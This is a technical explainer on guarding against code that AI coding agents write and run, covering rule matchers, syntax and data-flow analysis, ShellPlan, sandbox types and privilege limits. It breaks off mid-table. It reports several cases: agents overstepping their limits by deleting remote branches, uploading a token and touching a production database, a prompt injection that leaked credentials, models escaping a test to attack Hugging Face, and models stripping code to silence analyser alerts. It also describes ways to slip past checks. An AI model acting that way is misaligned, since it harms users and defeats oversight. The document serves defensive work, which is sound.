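# Running Agent-Written Code with Static Analysis, Sandboxes and Stepwise Privileges

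## Why agent-written code needs more than one safeguard

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs and shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) and runs them to carry out a task. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, run tests, move data and publish software. The agent often works on the programmer's machine with the programmer's access, so bad code can delete files, leak passwords or change a live service before anyone has looked at it. Engineers use three kinds of safeguard to prevent this. Static analysis examines the code before it runs, and a sandbox confines the code while it runs. Graduated privileges give the code little access at first and add more in steps, as there is more reason to trust it. All three are older than language models, and each has gaps that the others only partly cover.

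### What happens when an agent works

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions to form a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

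Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The last step executes code that did not exist when the user made the request. According to the guide, the agent can run any terminal command that the user could run, including build tools, package managers and scripts.

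People often run code written by others, but their usual reasons for trusting it apply poorly to code written by agents. Other people have usually read a colleague's program, it worked yesterday, and today's version is mostly the same. An agent writes new code for each step, so the fact that the last script ran safely is weak evidence that the next one will.

Often nobody reads the agent's new code. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. The 93% alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may well deserve approval. In current versions, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) reviews most actions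 in the user's place unless the user chooses otherwise.

An agent can also be misled by what it reads, because command output, web pages and file contents enter the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels the messages in its prompt by role to indicate how much weight each should have, but these labels are only guidance and cannot stop the model from following the wrong text. A model sometimes follows an instruction that a person would probably ignore, such as a sentence in a file telling the reader to delete the backups.

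### Four causes of dangerous actions

The March 2026 account from Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

The first is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work in a version-control system). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In other incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and an agent attempted to alter a production database. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving and the agent has no hostile intent.

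An agent can also make an honest mistake by misjudging how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In one example from September 2026, a developer said Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are pointers in Windows to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the working files and deleted what it found there. The incident also wrecked the project's version history. The story rests on one developer's post, since deleted, so the details are less certain than the exact figures suggest.

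These causes can overlap. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had not authorised it to guess, and it may also have been mistaken about whose job it was.

The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a file, a web page or a tool's output to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. The fourth is a misaligned model, typically one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see this in practice. In July 2026, however, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned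 models* attributes the intrusion to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. If so, the models were still working on the task they had been given, which makes the case partly one of extreme overeagerness.

Anthropic blocks the action whichever of the four causes is behind it, but the cause still matters to someone designing safeguards. An overeager or mistaken agent has no reason to disguise its code, while an attacker steering an agent may shape the code to get past a check. Saltzer and Schroeder made this distinction in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their definition of protection excludes features that are useful only for preventing mistakes, and they warned against claiming that a system with only such features provides any security.

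### The terms

An effect is anything code does to the world outside itself, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. A program that adds up numbers in memory and stops has no effects worth guarding against. Some effects are easy to reverse. For example, Claude Code copies a file before editing it so the user can restore the earlier version, but this does not work for actions on remote databases or deployed services. The safeguards protect the host, which is the computer and the accounts outside the sandbox.

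A privilege is permission to perform a kind of operation on a given resource. For example, reading a folder and writing to it are separate privileges. A policy is the set of rules for which effects to allow, refuse or send for review.

Static analysis means examining code, without running it, to find out what it could do. A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits the files, network and system functions that running code can reach. Either the operating system's own rules or a separate virtual machine can enforce it. An instruction in the prompt to stay inside one folder is not a sandbox, because the instruction can't stop the model from leaving the folder. A sandbox confines only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

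An agent makes a boundary request when it needs something its sandbox does not permit. The reviewer is the person or model that decides whether to allow such a request or some other risky action. Users can avoid repeated questions by setting an allow rule, a standing instruction to let a named command or tool run without asking. Any check, human or automatic, can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Both rates matter, because a check that refused everything would have a miss rate of zero but would be unusable.

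In graduated privilege escalation, an agent starts with a baseline set of privileges and is authorised to receive more step by step. "Privilege escalation" alone usually means an attack in security writing, in which a program or an intruder exploits a flaw to gain rights that nobody meant to give. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* mentions two familiar tools for authorised escalation, the Unix command sudo and the User Account Control feature in Windows, which let a user apply administrator's rights temporarily, for one task. A grant that ends by itself after a set time is called a lease.

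In a privilege escalation attack, the program takes the privilege itself instead of being granted it by a policy or a reviewer outside its control. This difference disappears if the reviewer is easy to persuade, because an agent can then argue its way to the same unneeded access that an attacker would gain through a flaw. For this reason, Anthropic keeps the agent's own explanations away from its classifier.

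### Least privilege and the trusted computing base

Graduated privileges are based on what Saltzer and Schroeder named least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that fails or errs can harm only what it can reach. They added that having fewer privileged programs leaves fewer to audit when something goes wrong. In the September incident, an agent rebuilding a test environment presumably needed to write to that environment but not to delete anything in the live project.

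A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless it has been explicitly permitted, even in cases nobody anticipated. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to shut out someone with a legitimate need, who soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should have been denied, and may go unnoticed for a long time.

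Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because nobody knows at the start what the agent's job will require. A request to fix failing tests may turn out to need a one-line edit, a new software package from the internet, or access to a database. An agent should therefore have only the permissions that its current task and context require. These permissions change as the task changes, and each expansion needs explicit authorisation, whereas a conventional set-up would let the agent inherit broad permissions from the day it is deployed. However, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that protection systems become much more complex once running programs can request changes to their own access, and they considered the handling of such changes at least as important as the fixed rules.

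These safeguards depend on the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software whose failure could break the policy. "Trusted" means only that the rest of the system relies on it, whether or not it is reliable. Anything outside the base can misbehave without gaining privileges beyond those it already holds. A sound design for a coding agent leaves the model and all the code it writes outside the base. The base includes the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls access to files and devices), the sandbox software, the harness, the stored policy and any reviewer with the power to grant requests. The agent must have no means of altering any of these, because a policy it could rewrite would not restrain it.

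The base should also be small. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that flaws that open unwanted access paths do not show up in normal use, because normal use seldom includes attempts to use those paths. Designers have to find such flaws by line-by-line inspection, which is feasible only for a simple mechanism.

Adding a safeguard does not automatically make a system safer. If a script runs outside the sandbox because a static analyser approved it, the analyser becomes part of the trusted computing base, and any harmful code it misses runs directly on the host. If the sandbox stays on whatever the analyser reports, that code still has to get past the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of arrangement, which they called separation of privilege. Their example was a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys held by different people, so no single accident or breach of trust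 can open it.

A second barrier helps most when it can catch what the first one misses, as the two incidents above show. A static check of the September deletion might have found only a command to clear a test folder, which was the job. The script's text may not reveal whether a name in that folder is a junction, because that depends on the disk. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the test folder could have stopped the deletion, provided it checked where each path really led. In the remote-branch incident, a static check could have flagged the explicit deletion command, but a sandbox around the local disk would have made no difference because the branches were deleted on a server. Neither barrier could have determined whether the user wanted those branches gone. Preventing an unwanted deletion in that case takes a reviewer who knows what the user asked for, or a baseline that leaves out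 the right to delete on the server.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Before the code runs | The program's text, including parts that a particular run would skip | Facts that only the run settles, such as where a link leads or what a server sends back |
| Sandbox | While the code runs | Each attempt to reach a file, the network or a system function under its control | The user's intention, and what happens at the far end of a permitted connection |
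| Graduated privileges | When the agent asks for more access, and when a grant ends | The request, the user's instructions and the record so far, as far as the reviewer receives them | What the code will later do with the access |

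## Checks made before the code runs

Static checks differ in how much detail they model the code in. The simplest compare the text of a command with a list of rules. Others analyze the program's grammatical structure, or follow values through the program to find its possible effects. More detailed checks usually detect more dangerous code but take longer to run, and no level of detail makes a check accurate for every program.

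### Matching commands against rules

A rule matcher compares the agent's proposed command with rules that a user or administrator has written. It returns one of three decisions: run the command, send it to a reviewer, or refuse it.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls the corresponding rules allow, ask and deny. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. For example, if a team denies every command of a cloud-storage program, it cannot allow the command that lists files.

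Codex similarly checks commands against rules. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule gives the opening words of a command, which Codex compares word by word with the agent's proposed command. If several rules match, the strictest applies. A rule can include examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex tests these when it loads the file, which catches some mistakes before the rule takes effect. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes allowing common harmless commands, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, while blocking certain dangerous ones or requiring approval for them. A command allowed by a rule also runs outside the sandbox.

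One line of shell text can chain several commands together, so a check that looked only at the start of the line would miss the rest. Codex and Claude Code both split the chain and check each part. Codex does this only for plain words joined by simple connectors. If the line contains variables, wildcards, redirected output or loops, Codex treats the whole script as a single command, and an allow rule for one harmless part does not approve the rest. Claude Code requests approval for any command it cannot fully parse.

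Rule matching is fast, and people can read the rules and predict what they will do. But the rules match the text of a command, and more than one command can usually start the same program. Anthropic's documentation warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. It recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold. If a rule allows the agent to run a Python script, the matcher also does not check what the script does, even though the agent may have just written it.

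### Screening the syntax tree

A checker first parses a script into a syntax tree. Each node is a construct in the language, such as a function call, and its branches are the parts of that construct, such as the function's name and arguments. The checker compares each node with a list of forbidden calls and returns the matches with their line numbers. Under a strict policy, any match prevents the program from running.

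Checking the program's syntax tree avoids some errors of plain text matching. The word "delete" in a comment or a printed message is not a function call, so it is not flagged, and unusual spacing makes no difference. However, the tree contains the names in the program but not the values they will have when it runs. If a program chooses which function to call while running, the tree shows only that it calls something. The checker then has to refuse all such indirect calls or allow them unexamined.

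Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply this approach to shell commands and add information about what each command means. Their checker rewrites a command into a standard form without running it, parses it, and computes four scores between 0 and 1:

- The semantic score (*s*<sub>sem</sub>) depends on what the command does, from harmless reading up to destruction.
- The path score (*s*<sub>path</sub>) depends on where it acts. Writing to a system file scores high and reading the same file scores low, but any access to a file of secrets scores high.
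- The pattern score (*s*<sub>pat</sub>) comes from 139 rules describing known dangerous patterns, most of them from public catalogues of attacks.
- The structural score (*δ*<sub>struct</sub>) rises with suspicious features of the syntax tree, such as nesting that could hide a command.

The checker combines these into a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

score = *w*<sub>sem</sub>*s*<sub>sem</sub> + *w*<sub>path</sub>*s*<sub>path</sub> + *w*<sub>pat</sub>*s*<sub>pat</sub> + *w*<sub>struct</sub>*δ*<sub>struct</sub>

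Both versions run commands below a lower threshold and block those at or above an upper threshold. The static version also blocks everything in between, while the full version sends those commands to a language model. Liu and colleagues tested both on 549 commands that they had not used for tuning, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless.

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | Mean time per command |
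|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules (22 patterns) | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| CARE, static version | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with a language model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |
| A language model judging every command | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's content-safety model | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.25 ms |

Most of the gain over keyword rules came from scoring what a command does and where it acts. Without the semantic score, the static version caught 42.3% of the dangerous commands, and without the path score it caught 52.7%. Removing the structural analysis lowered the detection rate by less than three percentage points.

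Even so, the static version missed almost a quarter of the dangerous commands, and its lead depends on the test set. On published exploit code, the keyword rules beat the full version of CARE by 81.5 to 66.3 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. In another test, a language model wrote 600 commands when asked for attacks, and 37.3% of them got past the static version and succeeded in a test container.

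Because most of an agent's commands are harmless, even a false-block rate of 1.8% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, the static version would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands in every 100,000, along with about 1,800 harmless ones. About 24 of every 25 blocks would then be mistakes, and a person reviewing each block would soon learn to expect a false alarm. But an agent can often get around a false block by trying another command. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent harmless tasks and up to five turns for each, it completed 64.3% with the static version and 65.3% with no checker.

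### Security analysers and data flow

Software teams already used static analysers to look for security flaws in code written by people. These tools take source code and return alerts, each tied to a line and a rule. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ones. Bandit builds the syntax tree of a Python program and runs a set of security tests on it. Semgrep searches for patterns written much like the source code and links each one to a standard category of weakness. CodeQL stores the code in a database and can trace how data moves between functions.

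This kind of tracing is called data-flow analysis, and it can find dangers that aren't visible in any single line. Suppose a script reads a password file into a variable, passes the variable to a function and sends the result to a website. Many harmless programs read files or send data to websites, so neither step is suspicious by itself. A data-flow analyser marks the value that came from the password file and carries the mark through each assignment and function call. If a marked value reaches a network call, the analyser raises an alert. Security writers call this taint analysis, with the password file as the source and the network call as the sink. It depends on having the right lists of sources and sinks. Lunghi and colleagues note that fixed lists cause even mature tools to raise false alarms and miss real dangers, because what counts as sensitive varies between applications.

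The same technique can produce a list of a program's possible effects. At each point in the program, the analyser works out what values each variable could hold. Where two branches meet, it keeps the values from both. In a loop, it repeats the calculation until no new values appear, or replaces the exact values with a broader description, such as "any text". Whenever the program interacts with anything outside itself, the analyser records the operation and its possible targets. The list might show that a script can read one settings file, can write to either of two log files, and cannot open a network connection. A harness can compare the list with the policy or use it to help set up a sandbox.

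*Static Program Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from Georgia Tech, distinguishes between whether a variable can have a certain value at a given point and whether it must. A safety check needs to find out what can happen, because a single possible run that deletes the wrong folder is enough to cause harm.

### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

Lecture slides from the University of Washington define two properties of an ideal analyser, soundness and completeness. A sound analyser never misses a violation of the property it checks, so its miss rate for that property is zero, but it may report violations that are not real. A complete analyser never reports a false violation, so its false-block rate is zero, but it may miss real ones.

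A list of effects is useful as a guarantee only if the analyser is sound. Let *E* be the set of effects that a program could actually have, *A* the set that the analyser lists, and *L* the set that the policy allows. The analyser is sound if *E* ⊆ *A*, meaning that the list leaves nothing out. If the harness runs only programs for which *A* ⊆ *L*, then *E* ⊆ *L*, so no program it runs can break the policy. The harness can still refuse a harmless program, because *A* may include forbidden effects that can never happen.

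Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, rules out an analyser that would avoid this drawback by being sound, complete and always giving an answer. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. For every such property, no procedure can give the right answer for all programs.

The proof shows that a perfect analyser could solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Suppose an analyser could always tell whether a program would ever write outside the project folder. For any calculation that touches no files, we could build a program that runs the calculation and then writes one file outside the folder. This program makes the forbidden write only if the calculation finishes, so the analyser's answer would show whether it finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can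 decide this for every calculation, so the perfect analyser cannot exist.

An analyser therefore has to miss some dangerous programs, refuse some harmless ones, or sometimes run forever without an answer. In the last case, the harness must still eventually stop waiting and either run the program or refuse it.

The theorem does not make any particular program impossible to judge, and many scripts that agents write are short and easy to analyse. It also does not apply to questions about a program's text. A checker can always tell whether a script contains the word "delete", but that does not show whether the script will delete anything. Wellesley College's lecture *Rice’s Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) gives two practical ways of coping with the theorem. One is to restrict the programs that the analyser has to handle, and the other is conservative approximation, which means erring on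 the safe side.

A simple file write shows what erring on the safe side involves. Suppose the policy allows writing only inside the project folder, and an agent produces this script:

```
folder = read_setting("output_folder")
write_file(folder + "/report.txt", results)
```

The setting on this user's machine is a folder inside the project, so the script is harmless. But the setting is not in the script, and an analyser that has only the script must treat `folder` as if it could be any text. The possible effects then include writing `report.txt` anywhere on the disk. Most of those places are forbidden, so a sound analyser has to refuse the script. It could accept the script only by assuming the setting was safe, and the same assumption would let through a script whose setting led to the live service's files.

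The script's text lacks a fact that the analyser needs, which is a more ordinary obstacle than Rice's theorem. Letting the analyser read the setting would help only if nothing could change the setting before the script ran. The agent could put a fixed folder name in the script, but the name might be a link to somewhere else, as in the September deletion. The harness could also leave the decision to a sandbox. Claude Code does something similar to refusing. It sends a command for approval if the command changes folder and then redirects its output to a location that the software cannot work out.

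People often expect a static analysis to be sound, meaning that its results cover every possible execution of the program. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto, reports that every practical whole-program analyser with a claim to precision and speed is unsound in some respect. Toolmakers treat soundness as an engineering choice and leave out some difficult language features, because covering them all would produce too many false alarms. An empty list of alerts therefore means only that the tool found none of the problems it was built to detect, and the program may still be unsafe.

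### What the analysers miss, and how models react to alerts

Lunghi and colleagues measured how much ordinary analysers miss in code written by language models, and whether telling a model about the alerts leads to safer code. They compared seven strategies on three models and three sets of Python tasks. One gave the model no feedback, and another had it criticise its own code without an analyser. Three used existing methods that analyse a finished program and rewrite it over several rounds. The two new strategies run Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, they go back to a point before the faulty line and give the model the warning before it continues.

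The researchers judged the results on three sets of tasks without relying on the analysers. They used security tests for SecEvalPlus and attacked the running programs for BaxBench. For RiskyPy, they used a language model as judge and compared its verdicts with those of two human experts.

On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model, but Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only about 5% of these insecure programs. RiskyPy's tasks were chosen because analysers raise alerts on them, and even there the tools missed 6% to 20% of the insecure programs. Of the working RiskyPy programs that the tools did flag, 39% to 52% were secure according to the judge.

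"Insecure" here mostly means that an outsider could exploit the program. The danger to the host is that the program does harm when the agent runs it, for example by deleting the wrong files, and these figures don't measure how often the tools miss that. The study also left out CodeQL, which is too slow to run after every line and might have found more. The RiskyPy results are less certain because the two experts agreed on only 66% of the programs they labelled. Still, tools that search for fixed patterns will also miss some harmful effects, since they find only what someone has written a pattern for.

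Giving the alerts to the model sometimes helped. On RiskyPy, one of the new strategies raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Self-criticism without an analyser reached 63.5%, but used more than ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model produces). Neither of the two older Qwen2.5 models improved significantly under any strategy. They could usually make a simple substitution, but they often broke the program when a repair required reorganising the code.

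Models also followed warnings that were wrong for the task. BaxBench requires each server program to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, yet they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. This cleared the alert but stopped other computers from connecting to the programs. Software developers, by contrast, tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves the code working.

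A related problem arises when the same analyser both guides the model and grades the result. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy between an analyser-guided strategy and no guidance, guidance significantly increased the share of working programs that had no alerts. The independent judge found a significant increase in working and secure programs in only two of them. A harness that kept returning alerts until they stopped could therefore end up with code that passes the check but is no safer. It would also need to rerun the task's own tests to check whether the model had broken anything.

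### Checking one command and running another

Shell commands are also difficult to check because the text a checker examines can differ from what the computer runs. The shell has its own complicated language. Before starting a program, it replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards into lists of matching file names, runs any nested commands and inserts their output, and sets where the program's output will go. The program then interprets its arguments by its own conventions.

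A checker has to predict how the shell will interpret a command, using a separate parser and separate assumptions. If its prediction differs from the shell's behaviour on some unusual piece of text, the checker approves one command and the shell runs another. This can happen even when both programs work as designed. In *ParseGap* (2026), Li tested eight production coding agents and found that all of them approved some commands whose effects broke the policy.

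Li's remedy, ShellPlan, interprets the command only once. It first compiles the text into a plan, a tree that states which programs will run, with which arguments, and where their input and output will go. ShellPlan accepts only a strict subset of Bash, a widely used shell language, and sends anything else to a reviewer. Restricting the programs that the checker has to handle is the first of the Wellesley lecture's two ways of coping with Rice's theorem.

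ShellPlan then compares the plan with the policy. It specifies the acceptable options and arguments for 20 common utilities and refuses everything else. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying whatever has not been explicitly permitted. If the plan passes, ShellPlan has the operating system start each program directly with the checked arguments, so no shell receives the original text. Some values, such as lists of matching file names, become known only at this stage, so ShellPlan fills them in and checks the arguments again. It also rechecks the destination of any redirected output when it opens the file.

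Li proves two results about this design. First, apart from a few fixed, read-only queries of its own, ShellPlan starts only programs that are in the approved plan and have passed the checks. Second, an approved plan can write only certain files and start only certain further programs. The second result assumes that the plan uses only the specified utilities, that programs and settings outside the project folder are trustworthy, and that each utility behaves as its specification describes. Li tested part of the last assumption by trying 1,213 options of the real utilities, and the specification was right every time about whether the option takes the next word as its value.

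In tests on six collections of attacks, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 cases under a read-only policy. Li also ran ten language models as agents on nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones. The attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs with no checker and in none with ShellPlan, which added a median delay of 1.28 milliseconds per task. A language model that judged each command let 6 of the 90 attacks succeed and took about six seconds per task.

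The zeros come from only 90 runs, so they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Li had also revised ShellPlan after two earlier rounds of auditing, which found 14 security flaws in total. A third round found one remaining edge case, which arises when the policy lets the agent write to the project folder.

Agents completed 74 of 100 harmless runs with ShellPlan, compared with 93 with no checker. Much of the loss came from tasks that Li had designed to require shell features outside ShellPlan's subset. Completions fell from 40 of 40 to 25 on those tasks, but only from 53 of 60 to 49 on standard development tasks. The stronger models usually found another way to write a refused command, and the six most capable completed 56 of their 60 harmless runs. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, compared with 33 without a checker. No human reviewer was available in these tests,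 so every command that ShellPlan would have referred to a person failed.

The share of harmless commands that ShellPlan admits also depends on how an agent writes them. Li replayed recorded sessions of agents working on real software projects. In one collection, ShellPlan admitted 75% of the steps that only read files. In another, it admitted none of the 108 such steps, because the agent began every command by changing folder, which ShellPlan does not support.

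The guarantee about effects does not cover running the project's own code, which is one of a coding agent's most common actions. When Li's policy allowed a standard test runner, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan approved had effects outside the policy, and all 44 were test runs. ShellPlan started the right program with the right arguments, but that program then ran whatever code was in the project, which can include code the agent has just written.

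## Sandboxes that limit running code

A sandbox can limit the code that an approved command, such as a test run, executes. It applies to a running program and everything that program starts, so the same limits apply whether a dangerous operation comes from the agent's command, a test file or a third-party package. A sandbox does not have to predict what code will do, but its boundary can have flaws and its policy can permit too much. Both problems led to public failures in 2026.

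### One command, step by step

Suppose an agent asks to run a project's tests. The policy lets commands read most files, write only in the project folder, and contact only one server, which supplies software packages.

The harness, which runs outside the sandbox, translates this policy into rules that the operating system can enforce. It then starts a small launcher program, which applies the rules to itself and replaces itself with the test runner. The test runner therefore never runs without the rules, and any program it starts inherits them. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, version-control tools, package managers and test runners in Codex all run under the same limits as the command that started them.

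An ordinary program can't access the disk directly, so to open a file it sends the kernel a request known as a system call. The kernel looks up the path, follows any links and applies the rules to the file it finds. For example, a test can write a temporary file in the project folder, but if it tries to overwrite a file in the user's home folder, the kernel returns an error and the file stays unchanged.

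This check uses facts that a static analyser may lack. In the earlier example of a script that took its output folder from a setting, the folder has a definite name by the time the script tries to write its report. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that when software other than the kernel checks paths, it must find out where a link leads before deciding whether the path is acceptable.

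Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that sends network requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the confined process. The process has no other access to the internet. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list of approved ones and asks the user about any new domain. Under the example policy, the tests could download a package from the approved server but could not send their results anywhere else.

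When a sandbox blocks an action, the agent usually sees an error message in the command's output. The agent can then find another way to do the step, skip it, or make a boundary request. The message may look like an ordinary fault, so an agent can waste several turns trying to fix code that already works.

### What the code shares with the host

Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's software the confined code can still reach. A flaw in any software it can reach could let the code escape. Letting it reach less reduces this risk, but the sandbox then has to supply more of its own software, which takes time to start and uses memory.

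Operating-system rules are the lightest type. The code runs as an ordinary process on the host's kernel, and the kernel refuses some of its requests. On Linux, several mechanisms do different parts of this job:

- Seccomp filters system calls, so a program can keep the ones it needs and lose the rest. The filter can see which call the program is making but cannot read the file name that goes with it. Seccomp can therefore stop a program from opening any files, but cannot permit one folder and forbid another.
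- Landlock does let a process limit itself to chosen folders, and the process needs no administrator's rights to do so.
- Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only and others are missing.

macOS's Seatbelt checks a program's requests against a written profile. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux by default. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt.

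A container packages a program with its own files, software libraries and network settings. It still runs on the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can expose the host, as with bubblewrap. A container's configuration can also block kernel features that other sandboxes need, so the Codex sandbox may not work inside one. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and turning the Codex sandbox off. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this only for trusted projects.

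Google's gVisor runs a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. This kernel handles most system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel. Code that breaks out of gVisor still has to get past that restriction. The extra step slows each system call, so a program that opens thousands of small files slows down more than one that mostly calculates. Anthropic uses gVisor containers on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat. The code cannot reach the user's computer, and its files last only for the session. This limits the possible damage, but it also prevents most of what programmers want a coding agent to do.

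A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several virtual machines, keeps each one out of the host's memory. Code that exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel must still get through the hypervisor, or through something the host has shared, to reach the host. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, is a hypervisor for small virtual machines. It simulates only a few devices, so the machines start faster and there is less code to attack.

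Anthropic built Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, around a full virtual machine. The guest can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selects and a settings folder. The user's folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without the right to delete. The last option would block a mistake like the September deletion, but an agent could still overwrite a file's contents.

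Language-level sandboxes rely on the runtime, the software that interprets or runs a program, instead of the kernel to limit what the program can do. WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that web browsers can run, is the best-known example. A WebAssembly program can use only the memory that the runtime gives it, and the format has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. The program can affect anything outside that memory only by calling functions that the runtime supplies, so it has no outside access by default. This suits small calculations better than a coding agent's usual work, because build tools and test runners start other programs and use many operating system functions.

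| Type | What the code shares with the host | What keeps the code in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and any files the rules leave visible | The host's kernel | Detailed rules to write and maintain |
| Container | The kernel | The host's kernel | Starting the container |
| gVisor | A restricted part of the kernel | gVisor, then the host's kernel | Starting the container, and slower system calls |
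| Virtual machine | The hardware, and any folders the host shares | The hypervisor | Starting a second operating system, and memory for it |
| WebAssembly | The runtime's process, and the functions it supplies | The runtime | Converting programs to the format |

Anthropic's comparison of its own products matches this order. The operating-system sandbox in Claude Code adds little delay, a container in claude.ai has to start up, and Cowork's virtual machine has to boot completely. Stronger isolation also makes monitoring harder. The security software that many companies use to monitor programs on employees' computers cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

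The lightest type of sandbox requires more of the user, who has to judge whether a shell command is safe when Claude Code tries to leave the sandbox. Anthropic considers this reasonable for programmers, who can read such commands, but not for the office workers who use Cowork. It therefore recommends choosing the strength of the isolation based partly on how well the user can supervise the agent.

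### Why a sandbox needs both file and network limits

Anthropic argues that limits on file access and network access don't work without each other. If code can read a private key and connect to any server, it can send the key away. If the network is blocked but the code can change any file, it can regain network access by tampering with programs or settings outside the sandbox.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the environment has to enforce these limits. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. All the runs used the same prompt, so they do not show how often such tricks succeed in general. The model's built-in defences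 had little to detect because they check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions.

Either a file limit or a network limit could have stopped that theft, but sandboxes need both because each has to leave some openings. An agent must read the project, which may contain passwords, and it often has to download packages. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project by default and restricts only where they can write. A private key elsewhere on the disk may therefore be readable, and the network limit has to stop commands from sending it out. Each new domain the user approves weakens that limit.

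Codex has no network access by default. If a user turns on network access, commands can connect to anything unless the user also turns on a separate set of destination rules. These rules block every outside destination the user hasn't allowed, and a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it. They also block addresses on the user's own machine and private network, where services often accept requests from any program that can reach them.

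Checking a domain name has a weakness similar to the parsing problem with shell commands. The proxy looks up the name and checks the resulting address, but the name can lead to a different address by the time the connection opens. OpenAI describes its check as a best effort that reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. It recommends that users who expect such attacks also enforce network limits at a lower level.

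### Working inside the limits

Codex offers two modes with a sandbox and one without. The table shows what each permits when the user has told Codex to ask before crossing a boundary.

| Mode | Files | Commands | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
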